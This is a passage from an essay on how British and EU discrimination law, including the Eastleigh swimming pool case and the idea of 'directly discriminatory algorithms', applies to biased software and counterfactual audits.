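European law gives less weight to intent. The British Equality Act 2010 defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably, because of a protected characteristic, than one "treats or would treat others". The word "would" lets a woman compare her treatment with that of a hypothetical man whose circumstances are not materially different from hers. EU directives use similar wording, and neither they nor the Act require a hostile motive. Once a claimant has shown facts that suggest discrimination, the burden of proof passes to the defendant, and a reliable flip could well be enough to shift it.

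The leading British case effectively used a switch test. Peter James and his wife, both 61, went swimming at a council pool in Eastleigh that admitted people of pension age free. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so she got in free and he paid 75 pence. In 1990 the House of Lords asked whether he would have received the same treatment but for his sex, and ruled in his favour. It made no difference that the council had only wanted to help pensioners.

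An auditor could easily have missed this. If the pool's software had stored only whether each visitor was a pensioner, switching "male" to "female" and leaving the rest unchanged would not have changed the decision. The decision flips only if the auditor also recalculates pension status, which requires no contested model of society because the law set pension age by sex alone.

Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that lawyers have been too quick to treat biased software as indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, and that some common forms of algorithmic bias are direct discrimination. The classification matters because a defendant can justify indirect discrimination as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, but usually cannot justify direct discrimination except in age cases. For example, in 2011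 the EU's Court of Justice stopped insurers from setting premiums by sex, even though sex helps to predict claims.

How far the argument applies depends on how closely a proxy is tied to the group. Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and a court could plausibly treat that word much as the House of Lords treated pension age. Income is a looser proxy because many women earn more than many men. A British bank that looked only at income would probably face a claim of indirect discrimination, and would have to show that its income threshold was a proportionate way to limit defaults.
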